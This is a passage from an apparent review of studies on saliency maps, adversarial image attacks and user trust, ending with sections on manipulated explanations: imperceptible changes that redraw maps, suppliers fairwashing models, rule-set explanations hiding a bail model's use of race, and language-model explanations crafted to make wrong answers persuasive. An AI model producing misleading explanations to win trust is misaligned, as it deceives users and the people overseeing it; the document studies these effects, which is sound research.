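|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Saliency maps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the AI would be right, just as Garcia and colleagues' participants expected an AI to read any road sign that they could read themselves. Saliency maps and examples both weakened this assumption. On the natural adversarial images, maps improved results by 23 points and examples by 10. The paper's text describes the improvement from maps as about four times as large, but its coefficients, 1.01 and 0.46, differ by a factor of only a little over two. People who saw both maps and examples reached 47%, slightly less than with maps alone. They would have reached 60% if the two effects had added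 up.

This is good evidence for the second premise, at least for errors of this kind. With maps, people expected an error on about half of the natural adversarial images but on only 5% of the photographs the AI labelled correctly, so the maps raised suspicion mostly where it was justified. Examples did worse in this respect, because they also made people expect errors on 12% of the correctly labelled photographs.

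Maps raised people's accuracy only from well below 50% to about 50%, the level expected from random guessing between two options. They gave people a reason to doubt the AI but did not let them predict its mistakes reliably. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) describes a similar pattern, in which maps made people more likely to expect a mistake even on pictures they found easy themselves.

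### Why the two experiments disagree

The pictures differ in what caused the error. When a classifier mislabels an unaltered photograph, it is responding to something already in the scene, such as an odd background or an unusual texture. Folke and colleagues suggest that maps helped because they show when a classifier attends to strange features. In an altered picture, the attack spreads small changes over the whole image, and the map can still highlight the main object. The wrong labels also differed. In one of Folke and colleagues' pictures, the classifier labelled an accordion a breastplate, and few people would draw the same map for both. In many of the attacked dog pictures, the attack only changed the label to a similar breed.

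Folke and colleagues used photographs that nobody had attacked, so their experiment can't show that saliency maps would reveal a perturbation. Müller's review nevertheless counts it as evidence about adversarial attacks. The maps did help more with natural adversarial images than with ordinary errors, but the difference was modest (0.29 on the regression's scale, standard error 0.13).

The tasks differed too, and this may matter more than the pictures. Folke and colleagues' participants had to work out what the AI had answered, while Nguyen and colleagues' participants saw the answer and had to judge it. People using an AI usually see its answer, and somebody who sees an accordion labelled "breastplate" doesn't need a map to know that the AI is wrong. The maps were most helpful when participants had to work out the AI's answer, which most users never have to do, although a supervisor who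 has to decide in advance when to watch an AI closely might.

In a review of the literature, Müller found that saliency maps were usually more helpful for understanding or predicting the AI when it was wrong, but helped users judge the image only when the AI was right. A user who wants protection from an attack has to judge the image when the AI is wrong, which is the case where the review gives the least reason to expect a map to help.

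### An experiment that counts agreement as protection

In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) reached the more favourable conclusion that explanations mitigate the impact of attacks on users. They attacked ImageNet pictures from 20 categories with an iterated version of the fast gradient method, which cut a classifier's accuracy from 77.3% to 8.0%. For each picture, five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers then saw the picture with the classifier's wrong label and said whether the label was relevant to it.

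In one version of the test, the workers saw the whole attacked picture. In the other, which took place three days apart to limit carry-over, they saw only the parts that LIME had selected. LIME is an explanation technique that works in four steps:

1. It divides the picture into segments.
2. It makes many copies of the picture, here 1,000, with random segments switched off, and runs the classifier on each.
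3. It fits a simple weighted sum that estimates how much each segment adds to the score for the predicted label, giving most weight to copies that are close to the original.
4. It keeps the segments with the highest weights, in this case the top eight.

Workers agreed with the attacker's label 22.0% of the time when they saw the whole picture and 30.8% of the time when they saw only the selected segments. Stock and Cisse treat this rise as an improvement. They count a prediction as correct if at least four out of five workers agree with it, and by that measure the classifier's error rate on attacked pictures falls from 76.8% with whole pictures to 70.7% with explanations.

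But a "yes" in this experiment meant agreeing with a label that the attack had produced, so the attack did less damage only in the sense that fewer people regarded its result as an error. The share of labels that workers rejected fell from 78% to 69%, which is a worse result if the goal is for users to catch attacks.

Whether the workers were wrong to agree depends on the picture. Many ImageNet photographs contain several things, but the official label covers only one. If the attack makes the classifier predict "tripod" and there is a tripod in the picture, a worker who agrees is right, and the explanation has helped them find it. Stock and Cisse report such cases, but also others, with labels such as "torch" and "honeycomb", in which the selected segments created an ambiguous context that made the label seem plausible. In those cases the explanation led people to accept a label they would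 mostly have rejected if they had seen the whole picture.

The paper doesn't report how many pictures were of each kind, so it's unclear how much of the 8.8-point rise was mistaken acceptance. None of the rise shows that people caught errors. An experimenter could separate the two kinds by asking other people to list everything they see in the whole picture, then checking whether the label is on the list. The test also included no correctly labelled pictures, so it doesn't show whether people would keep accepting correct predictions.

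Hiding most of the picture probably caused much of the effect. A normal saliency map appears over or beside the image, so the user can still see that the "honeycomb" is part of something else. Workers who saw only eight segments lacked that context, which was the information they most needed. They might have agreed with the attacker much less often if they had seen the full picture with the same segments outlined.

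One of Stock and Cisse's pictures does support the first premise. On a clean photograph of a jeep, the explanation highlights the parts that support "jeep". After the attack, the classifier labels the photograph "ambulance", and the explanation shifts to regions that include a red cross. Seeing this change would help someone predict the classifier's answer, but the newly highlighted regions are also the best available evidence for "ambulance". A map that fits the wrong label well can therefore help users predict an AI's mistake, while making the label more believable to someone deciding whether it is right. That would account for much of the disagreement between the experiments.

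### What newer studies add

All three experiments, the oldest from 2017, used ResNets, a family of image classifiers from the mid-2010s. A current model would make different mistakes and produce different maps, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The findings about users are more likely to hold, since people will probably still be convinced by a map that highlights where they would have looked themselves.

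Some newer studies each cover only half of the problem. The 2025 paper on salient information includes a survey in which people looked at 50 pictures of birds and said whether each had been altered. Every bird appeared in a clean version and at four strengths of attack, from 1 to 8 steps out of 255, so the survey can show how strong a perturbation must be before people see it. This helps in judging experiments like Nguyen and colleagues', where an attack strong enough to survive JPEG compression may also have been noticeable. But the survey did not ask participants to decide whether to believe a classifier.

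*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) instead had 65 graduate students rate maps from classifiers with and without adversarial training, but did not show them an attack. A full test of the safeguard would combine the two designs. People would judge labels for clean and faintly altered pictures, with or without a map. Most of the labels would be right, as they are in ordinary use. Trust ratings before the first attack and at the end would show whether people who caught more attacks also came to trust the system less.

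## Whether saliency maps raise trust regardless of accuracy

A saliency map that highlights a sensible part of a picture can make a wrong prediction look convincing, so maps may raise trust even if they don't help people catch errors. The claim that maps inflate trust means that they raise it by the same amount whether the prediction is right or wrong.

If $T$ stands for average trust, a map can make these two differences:

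$$\Delta_{\text{right}} = T_{\text{map, right}} - T_{\text{no map, right}} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{wrong}} = T_{\text{map, wrong}} - T_{\text{no map, wrong}}$$

The claim holds if $\Delta_{\text{right}} = \Delta_{\text{wrong}} > 0$. Trust can be a rating here, or the share of predictions that people accept.

In a hypothetical example, a saliency map raises the share of right labels people accept from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong labels they accept from 50% to 60%. The map therefore raises trust by 10 points whether or not the AI is right. If the AI labels 80 of 100 pictures correctly, people with the map accept 8 more right labels and 2 more wrong ones. They make 6 more appropriate decisions and could honestly say that the map helped. If an attacker then makes the AI wrong about 80 of the 100, the same map leads people to accept 2 more right labels and 8 more wrong ones, so they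 make 6 fewer appropriate decisions than they would without it.

The claim that saliency maps raise trust regardless of accuracy is false if maps have no effect on trust, raise it only for right predictions, or lower it for wrong ones. Strictly speaking, it is also false if maps raise trust more for wrong predictions than for right ones, although that would be worse for users. Confirming the claim is harder, because researchers have to find a clear rise in trust and show that it is nearly equal for right and wrong predictions. Finding no significant difference between the two in a small experiment isn't enough to show that they are nearly equal.

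A proper test therefore needs a group that sees no saliency maps, a fair number of both correct and incorrect predictions, and a separate trust score for each type of prediction.

### What people accept and what they expect

Three of the experiments above recorded people's decisions in enough detail to estimate both differences. Nguyen et al. counted how often people accepted the AI's label. Folke et al. and Alqaraawi et al. asked people to predict the AI's answer, which shows how often they expected it to be right. The table gives the change that maps made, in percentage points, on unattacked pictures.

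| Experiment and type of map | What people did | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, ImageNet, Grad-CAM | Accepted the label | +3 | +2 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, dogs, Grad-CAM | Accepted the label | +3 | +3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, ImageNet, extremal perturbation | Accepted the label | +1 | +1 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, dogs, extremal perturbation | Accepted the label | +4 | +10 |
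| Folke and colleagues, ordinary photographs | Expected the AI to be right | −2 | −17 |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues, cats and horses | Expected the AI to be right | 0 | −9 |

The first three rows are about as consistent with maps having no effect as they are with the inflation claim. Rises of 1 to 3 points could easily be chance in groups this small, and the true gap between the two differences could be as large as 10 points in either direction. Only the dog pictures with extremal perturbation show a rise that is probably real, and there the maps mostly made people accept wrong labels.

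The last two rows contradict the claim. The figures for Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment are calculated from their reported results for all participants and for those who saw maps, assuming two groups of equal size. People without maps expected the network to correctly identify about 63% of the pictures it got wrong, compared with about 54% for people with maps. Expectations for the pictures it got right stayed close to 79%. Participants overestimated the network, expecting it to be right 67.3% of the time when it was right on only 6 of the 14 pictures (42.9%), and the maps seem to have reduced this overestimate on the pictures the network got wrong.

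This result is tentative. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about separate kinds of outcome, partly because they did not fully balance the order of the tasks. The maps also appeared only beside the examples, so they could teach people how the network tends to behave but could not make a particular answer look convincing.

Maps did change what those participants paid attention to. Of the features that people with maps thought the network used, 84% were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs. The figure was 55% for people without maps, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. But participants' average confidence in their own forecasts was about the same with and without maps (p = 0.770). Confidence in a forecast isn't trust in the network, but if maps gave people a false sense of understanding, they would probably have raised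 that confidence.

The claim that saliency maps raise trust regardless of accuracy is poorly supported when people have to predict what the AI will do, but it could still be true when they already see its answer.

### Same classifier, different maps

Most research on explanations and trust relies on self-reported trust, and most of it can't test whether saliency maps raise trust regardless of accuracy. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Explainability was the most common topic, covered in 20 papers with mixed results. Twenty-four of the studies measured trust only by self-report, and just five combined self-reports with a measure of behaviour.

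Some studies measured understanding as well as trust. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that keeps only positive contributions and mostly highlights edges. The 168 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each worked with one type of map. For each of 12 ImageNet categories, they saw three pictures with maps, estimated what percentage of that category's pictures the classifier got right, and then predicted which of six further pictures it would get right. At the end, they rated their trust from 1 to 5.

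| Type of map | Trust in the classifier | Average error in estimated accuracy | Further pictures misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.19 | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 3.27 | 21.3 points | 40% |

People shown Grad-CAM maps estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than the other two groups, but trust was practically the same in all three. Well-calibrated users would also show equal trust, since all three groups judged the same classifier, so the result doesn't show that trust is independent of understanding. The experiment also had no group without maps, so it could not detect an effect shared by all three map types, such as raising or lowering trust by half a point.

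Kares and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the classifier's true accuracy, but ignored whether it was too high or too low. An average error of 18 points could therefore mean that people overestimated the classifier's accuracy, underestimated it, or some of each. Analyzing the direction of the errors would show whether people with maps overrate a classifier, and adding a group without maps would show whether the maps are the cause.

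The participants seem to have been overconfident. After reading the instructions and doing two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use saliency maps to evaluate a classifier. They then misjudged 37 to 40% of the pictures, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Trust also didn't depend on how faithful the maps were, but faithfulness is hard to measure. Guided backpropagation did best on a common test that blacks out pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the classifier loses its prediction. Grad-CAM did best on a similar test that puts the pixels back into a blurred picture. Since the two tests give different results, we can hardly expect users to trust the most faithful map more.

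### Trusting an X-ray classifier without understanding it

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (*GANterfactual*, 2022) found a bigger gap between trust and understanding. They trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and compared LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation with counterfactual images, which are versions of an X-ray altered so that the classifier changes its answer. The 118 people in the analysis, only eight of whom had any experience in health care, predicted the AI's diagnosis for 12 X-rays and then rated their trust.

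People shown counterfactual images predicted the AI's output far better than people shown either type of saliency map (d = 1.47 and 1.55). This makes sense for pneumonia, which appears on an X-ray as a cloudy area in the lungs that would be clear in a healthy person. A map can highlight that area whether it is cloudy or clear, whereas a counterfactual image makes the cloudiness appear or disappear. Several people shown maps concluded that the AI was looking at other organs, and one listed the spine, heart, abdomen and armpits.

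Mertes and colleagues found that users trusted the AI significantly more with counterfactual images than with layer-wise relevance propagation (d = 0.58), but not significantly more than with LIME. They conclude that LIME users trusted the AI about as much as counterfactual users did but understood it less, and that the LIME users' trust "might not be justified".

The paper's most interesting finding about trust depends on this comparison, but the reported statistics are inconsistent. The paper gives a test value of −0.29 with a p-value of 0.07, but a test value that close to zero would give a p-value above 0.7, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. If the test value is correct, the two groups trusted the AI almost equally, as the paper concludes. If the error is in the test value instead, the LIME group probably trusted the AI noticeably less, with an effect not much smaller than the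 one for the other type of map.

The AI was the same in every group and deserved the same overall trust, so even if LIME users did trust it as much as the others, this wouldn't show that their trust was inflated. Users who understand the AI less well are worse at telling when to trust it. This is a problem with calibration in the demanding sense, which a single rating at the end can't measure.

These participants also had little basis for adjusting their trust to the AI's accuracy. The classifier got 91.7% of its test images right, but the researchers chose 12 images for the study so that it was right on six and wrong on six. Participants learned the AI's decision after each image, but with little medical knowledge they could rarely have known whether it was correct. Their trust ratings should have been low if they were judging the AI on those 12 images, but high if they were judging its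 usual performance.

One of the study's results separates participants' correct predictions from their incorrect ones. People who saw counterfactual images were more confident in their predictions than people who saw saliency maps, and the extra confidence came from correct predictions. Breaking down trust in the AI by whether its diagnosis was correct would come close to testing the claim that saliency maps raise trust regardless of accuracy. That test would need participants who can read an X-ray and a group that sees no explanation.

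### Ratings that ask about the explanation

Two studies from 2026 asked participants to rate their trust after every explanation instead of once at the end. These ratings are more detailed but arguably even less informative about calibration.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, the 65 graduate students rated plain gradient maps for 20 small pictures, half of clothes and half of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. Every picture came with maps from three networks. The first was trained normally, the second was trained adversarially, and the third was trained adversarially with an added step that blurs its internal feature maps. Students rated their agreement with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" from 1 to 5. The accuracy figures in the table are for CIFAR-10.

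| Training | Trust rating | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.02 | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial | 3.08 | 80.5% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.14 | 80.8% | 53.9% |

Trust rose by one point while accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 10 percentage points. The more trusted networks are much harder to attack, though, so whether they deserve more trust depends on how common attacks are. On these figures, the adversarially trained network is more accurate overall only if attackers alter more than about 17% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. The threshold for the clothing pictures is about 15%. Few users face attacks that often, so most would be better off with the network whose maps they trusted least, unless the errors that attackers cause are much more harmful than ordinary ones.

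The students had only the maps to judge by. Adversarial training makes a network's output react less to irrelevant pixels, so its gradient maps look cleaner. The students called the maps from ordinary training "too noisy" and praised the blurred version for matching the object better. But the cleaner maps were hardly more faithful in the paper's test of how much accuracy drops when the most highlighted pixels are removed. Adversarial training moved the score for gradient maps from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.22 to 0.21 on the clothing images.

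The statement itself would be a poor measure of calibration even in a better experiment, for several reasons:

- A group without maps can't answer it, because it begins "Based on this explanation". There is no baseline from which trust could have risen.
- It mixes an opinion of the map with an opinion of the label. Someone who sees a picture of a shoe labelled "shoe" knows that the label is right. If the map beside it is a mess of speckles, they may still disagree with the statement, because the map gave them no reason to believe the label.
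- People have to say what their trust is based on, and they may not know. A student who recognises the shoe at once may credit the map for a judgement they would have made anyway.
- The averages combine all 20 pictures, so they hide whether people trusted right labels more than wrong ones.

The last problem is easy to fix by including wrong labels and reporting the results for them separately. Fixing the others requires a different question, such as "How likely is it that this label is correct?", which people can answer with or without a map.

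*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) asked 39 nurses and doctors about a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The model uses tables of measurements, so its counterpart to a saliency map is a list showing how much each measurement, such as heart rate, added to the predicted risk. The clinicians also saw counterfactual explanations and if-then rules, and they rated from −2 to +2 whether each explanation had increased their trust in the model's predictions. The lists scored 0.54, the counterfactuals 0.37 and the rules 0.30.

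The clinicians slightly agreed that every type of explanation had increased their trust. But there was no group without explanations to compare them with, and the scale could not clearly record a loss of trust, because disagreeing could mean either that trust had fallen or that it had not changed. All five patients were also high-risk cases, based on real patients near the top of the model's risk scale, with some measurements adjusted to look worse. An expert confirmed that they seemed to be at high risk, and the model rated them that way too, so the clinicians never saw it raise a clear false alarm or miss a patient in danger. The study shows that clinicians like to have an explanation when a model gives a high risk score to a patient who does look ill.

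Besides asking for opinions, Brown and colleagues had clinicians rank the five measurements that mattered most for each patient and let them revise the ranking after each explanation. Clinicians changed 0.81 positions on average after seeing a list, compared with 0.68 after a rule and 0.54 after a counterfactual. The lists therefore had at least a small influence on how clinicians thought about the patient. That influence is useful if the model is right but could do harm if it is wrong. Brown and colleagues warn that earlier studies found worse decisions when explanations accompanied incorrect predictions.

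### Displays that lower trust

Saliency maps don't always raise trust. Kares and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Rong and colleagues, in which only about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation, or with randomly generated ones, found a positive effect on trust.

Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, report a case where heatmaps reduced trust. Their experiment is one of the few with a group that saw no heatmaps. The 209 people in the main sample each worked with an AI on 50 pictures and rated their trust after every 10. Some did an easy task, judging from body shape whether a person was obese, and others did a much harder one, judging from a face whether a person was drowsy. In an earlier experiment, 129 other people had rated from 1 to 5 how well each heatmap let them interpret what the AI had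 done.

On the harder task, displaying a heatmap in itself lowered trust, while the heatmap's interpretability raised it. The net effect is the sum of the two. As a hypothetical example, if displaying any heatmap lowered trust by 1.2 points and each point of interpretability raised it by 0.4, a heatmap would increase trust overall only if its interpretability score was above 3.

| Interpretability of the heatmap | Effect of displaying it | Effect of its interpretability | Total effect on trust |
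|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −1.2 | +1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.2 | +1.6 | +0.4 |

In this example, a confusing heatmap lowers trust and a clear one raises it. The figure of −1.2 alone describes a heatmap with an interpretability of zero, which can't exist on a scale that starts at 1. Maehigashi and colleagues gave the value zero to people who saw no heatmap. So the finding that "just displaying" heatmaps reduced trust doesn't necessarily mean that people who saw heatmaps trusted the AI less than people who didn't. Whether they did depends on how interpretable the heatmaps were.

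The loss of trust may also have been reasonable. The hard-to-interpret heatmaps came from models trained on pictures with their backgrounds left in, which had learned to rely on irrelevant details. For the clear heatmaps, the researchers removed the backgrounds before training. Someone who sees that an AI relies on the wall behind a person to decide whether that person is drowsy has a good reason to trust it less. The trust ratings can't show whether people were also more suspicious of the wrong answers, because each rating covers ten answers. In half of the experiment's conditions, people accepted or rejected the AI's answers one at a time. Researchers could separate those decisions by whether the AI was right or wrong to estimate both differences in the inflation claim.

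Explanations can also lower trust when they shouldn't. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study by Springer and Whittaker of a system that estimated the emotional tone of people's writing and highlighted the words it used. Users thought less of its performance after using it, because the highlights made them realise that it added up single words and ignored the context. The word scores were accurate, but users wrongly took this simple method as a sign that the system worked badly. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar finding by Honeycutt and colleagues that merely seeing a system's internal reasoning sometimes reduced trust.

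The clearest evidence that highlights can inflate trust comes from text. In a study by Lai and Tan, summarised by Alqaraawi and colleagues, people identified fake reviews with the help of a classifier that highlighted words. The highlights increased people's trust in the classifier's predictions even when the researchers had chosen the words at random. Random highlights contain no information about whether a prediction is right, so any trust they add is undeserved. A simple experiment could test this with images by showing some people real heatmaps, others heatmaps from different pictures, and others none. If the mismatched heatmaps raised trust as much as the real ones, people would be responding to the presence of a heatmap and ignoring its content. Maehigashi and colleagues' results suggest that mismatched heatmaps would raise trust less, at least on hard tasks, where people responded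 to the quality of the heatmap.

### Rejecting a bad model

The best defence of explanations is that they were never meant to make people trust a good model more. Teso and colleagues conclude from user studies that explanations help people reject models that misbehave, but that there is less evidence that they build trust in trustworthy models. They link this to some participants' tendency to trust AI too much from the start. If people already expect a model to be right nearly every time, an explanation can't raise their trust much, but it can lower it a lot. Folke and colleagues' participants had high expectations, which fits this account well.

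The classic demonstration comes from the paper that introduced LIME, and Alqaraawi and colleagues retell it. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves stood in snow. Participants saw ten of its predictions and said whether they would trust it. Their trust fell after they saw explanations for the same predictions, which showed that the classifier relied on the snow. The explanations helped them, because such a classifier can do well in tests that use similar pictures and then fail on a husky in snow. Teso and colleagues give the more serious example of models that rely on watermarks in their training images.

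The demonstration has no good classifier for comparison, so it can't show that people distinguish good models from bad ones. They might have lost trust in any classifier after seeing explanations, as Springer and Whittaker's users did with an accurate system. It is also an easy case, because the snow is in a different place from the animal. Maps don't show which feature of a highlighted object mattered, so users could miss that a model relies on the wrong feature of the right object. The pneumonia study shows how poorly maps work when the important feature is a texture.

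Even if this defence is right, maps can still inflate trust in individual predictions. A hospital could use maps to reject an X-ray classifier that relies on watermarks, and its doctors could still trust the better replacement too much when it makes mistakes. Adversarial attacks exploit this situation because they work on models that have no obvious fault. If the wolf classifier had based its predictions on the animals, its maps for ordinary pictures would have given people no reason to reject it. They would have been right to keep it, but they would also have trusted it on the first picture that somebody had altered.

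## What happens when the explanation itself is manipulated

In the experiments on attacked pictures, the researchers assumed that the explanations were not manipulated while the classifier was under attack. They changed the pictures and then ran the mapping program as usual. But an attacker who can alter a picture can also choose changes that affect the map, and the supplier of an AI system decides which explanations users see.

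### What an attack can do to a map

Suppose a classifier shows a saliency map with every label, and somebody tampers with a picture of a stop sign. The result could be any of these:

- The label changes to "speed limit" and the map reveals that something is wrong, for instance by colouring a patch of sky. A user who checks the map has a reason to reject the label.
- The label changes to "speed limit" but the map still colours the middle of the sign, as it did before the attack. The map then reassures the user about a label they should reject.
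- The label stays "stop sign" but the map now colours the sky. A user who relies on maps may reject a correct label, or decide that the whole system is broken.

A map can fail to reveal a wrong label even if nobody has manipulated the map. This happened with the attacked collie in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, which was labeled as a similar breed. An attacker who also targets the map could try to keep it from revealing a label for something that looks nothing like the pictured object. This is presumably harder, because one small change to the picture has to produce both the wrong label and a misleading map.

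An attacker who wants people to abandon a good system could change only the map. The system would remain just as accurate, so a company that monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

### Changing the map but not the answer

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that they could turn a network's explanation map into almost anything they chose by making barely visible changes to the picture, while the network's output stayed about the same. In one demonstration, the new map showed text stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

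This works because a plain gradient map shows how steeply the score changes with each pixel, and the steepness can change a lot where the score barely moves. An invented score that depends on a single pixel value $x$ shows how:

$$S(x) = 0.9 + 0.001\,\sin(1000x)$$

At $x = 0$, the score is 0.900 and its slope is 1, so the pixel looks bright on the map. Raising $x$ to 0.00157, a change far too small for anyone to see, moves the score only to 0.901 but reduces the slope to 0, so the pixel looks black on the map.

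Dombrowski and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how far somebody can manipulate a map, based on the network's geometry. For a plain gradient map, a limit of this kind has the form

$$\|\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x)\| \le K\,\|\delta\|$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the picture and $K$ is the fastest rate at which the slope changes nearby. In the example, $K$ is 1000, so a change of 0.00157 can shift the slope by up to 1.57. In a smoother network with a $K$ of 10, the same change could shift it by only about 0.016.

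Dombrowski and colleagues used their limit to design defences, which they describe as effective. But a map can resist manipulation without being informative. For example, the object maps in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment ignored the classifier, so an attacker could not have changed them by manipulating its gradients. A good defence has to stop tampering from changing the map while still letting the map change when the reasons for the prediction change.

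### A supplier who alters the model

Smoothing a network helps an honest supplier against outsiders, but the supplier may be the one who wants to mislead users. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) argues mathematically that a supplier can train a model to produce whatever explanations they like. The paper treats realistic pictures, which are a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels, as a surface within a larger space. The supplier can keep the model's answers for these pictures the same while choosing how its score changes in directions that lead off the surface. A gradient map shows changes in those directions as well as along the surface, so the supplier's choice alters the explanation.

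In the simplest case, two pixels have the same value in every realistic picture. One model uses only the first pixel and another uses only the second. They give the same answer for every realistic picture, so they score the same on any accuracy test that uses such pictures, but each model's explanation map highlights a different pixel. A supplier could pick the model whose map looks more reasonable.

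One defence would be to remove the part of the gradient that leads off the surface. In realistic pictures the two pixels always change together, so the corrected map would give each of them half the credit, whichever model it explained. This would stop the supplier from choosing which pixel the map highlights, but it would also stop users from finding out which pixel the model uses. That hardly matters for pixels, but it does matter if one feature is a defendant's race and the other is a stand-in for it.

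### Hiding race and gender from law students

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how such a substitution affects trust. Their data covered about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the US, with 37 features for each. They asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students mostly wanted it to ignore race and gender and to consider previous jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that did the reverse and was 83% accurate.

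In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, which were simpler rule sets that imitated the model's answers. The students then said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model's answers | Students who would deploy it |
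|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

An explanation can leave out race and still match the model closely because other features are correlated with race. The third explanation accurately reproduced the model's answers but did not reflect how the model reached them. The students trusted it despite a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

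The students used explanations to reject a bad model, as people did with the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, but only when the explanation mentioned race and gender. This weakens the argument that explanations protect users by exposing bad models, because whether they do depends on who writes them.

Each group had only about ten people. The difference between about 10% and at least 70% is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 70% and 88% amounts to one or two students. The paper's headline figure, that the third explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, is also fragile because only one of the eleven students who saw the model's real rules trusted it. If a second had, the figure would have been half as large.

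Lakkaraju and Bastani also let the other six students explore different explanations interactively, which can show how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. This is encouraging, but with six people, the true share who would trust it could be as high as about 64%.

### Explanations that steer decisions

The law students who rejected the model could see something they objected to. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested manipulated explanations that users might find harder to notice. Participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, or judged whether a text was biased or toxic. Everyone saw the same AI predictions, with a score for how much each feature or word had contributed. Some saw scores from LIME or SHAP, a similar method, while others saw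 scores that the researchers had altered to push them towards a particular decision. Between 46 and 92 people saw each kind of explanation in each task.

When explanations were manipulated to bias people against a group, people's decisions became less fair. The researchers measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups. For example, if people wrongly expect reoffending from 30% of the Black defendants who don't reoffend but only 20% of the white defendants who don't, the gap is 10 percentage points. This gap grew significantly on one of the two fairness measures in three of the four tasks, and marginally in the toxicity task.

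People did not rate the altered explanations significantly differently from the ordinary ones on transparency, usefulness or understandability, and their trust in the AI did not differ significantly either. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong. That is plausible, although usefulness ratings only indirectly show whether someone suspects tampering. Trust ratings alone would not have revealed the effect on decisions.

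The researchers also altered explanations to help people follow the AI when it was probably right and reject its advice when it was probably wrong. This significantly improved accuracy in three of the four tasks. The exception was again toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Users helped by an unfaithful explanation still don't know why the AI made its prediction, and they would have no obvious way to tell if someone started steering them towards worse decisions.

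### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Language models can explain an answer in fluent prose, which gives an attacker more to manipulate than a heatmap or a list of scores does. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied an attacker who changes only how the explanation presents an already incorrect answer, without altering the question, the model or the answer itself.

The participants were 205 people from a US university and Mechanical Turk. Each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions in random order, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Ten answers were right and had valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, with explanations written to make them convincing. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose a reason for their rating.

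The main measure is the trust miscalibration gap. The paper's introduction describes it as showing how often people continue to trust wrong outputs, but the formula in the latest version compares average ratings:

$$\Delta T(q,s) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_B(q))\big]$$

- $q$ is the question and $s$ is the style of the persuasive explanation.
- $e_A$ is the explanation for the wrong answer and $e_B$ is the one for the right answer.
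- $T$ is the trust rating that user $u$ gives.
- $\mathbb{E}_u$ means the average over users.

Suppose four people rate the explanation of a wrong answer 5, 4, 6 and 3, an average of 4.5. Four others see the right answer to the same question and rate its explanation 5, 6, 4 and 5, an average of 5. The gap is 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, so people trusted the wrong answer slightly less. A gap of zero would mean they trusted both equally, and a positive gap would mean they trusted the wrong answer more. On this scale, users who gave every right answer a 7 and every wrong answer a 1 would have a gap of −6.

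The averages highlighted in the paper, 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, cover only the ratings for which participants named the explanation as their reason. The gap of −0.06 is not statistically significant. The last row of the table gives the averages for all ratings, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Reason for the rating | Share of ratings, wrong answers | Share of ratings, right answers | Trust, wrong answers | Trust, right answers |
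|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65.0% | 64.5% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 19.9% | 24.6% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Trust or distrust in AI | 14.4% | 10.6% | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| All ratings, including other reasons | 100% | 100% | 4.43 | 4.81 |

The overall gap is therefore −0.38, which is still small but about six times the highlighted one. Someone who recognises a wrong answer will probably give their own knowledge as the reason, so counting only ratings based on the explanation leaves out many of the errors people caught. The introduction also mentions a positive gap, which neither pair of averages supports.

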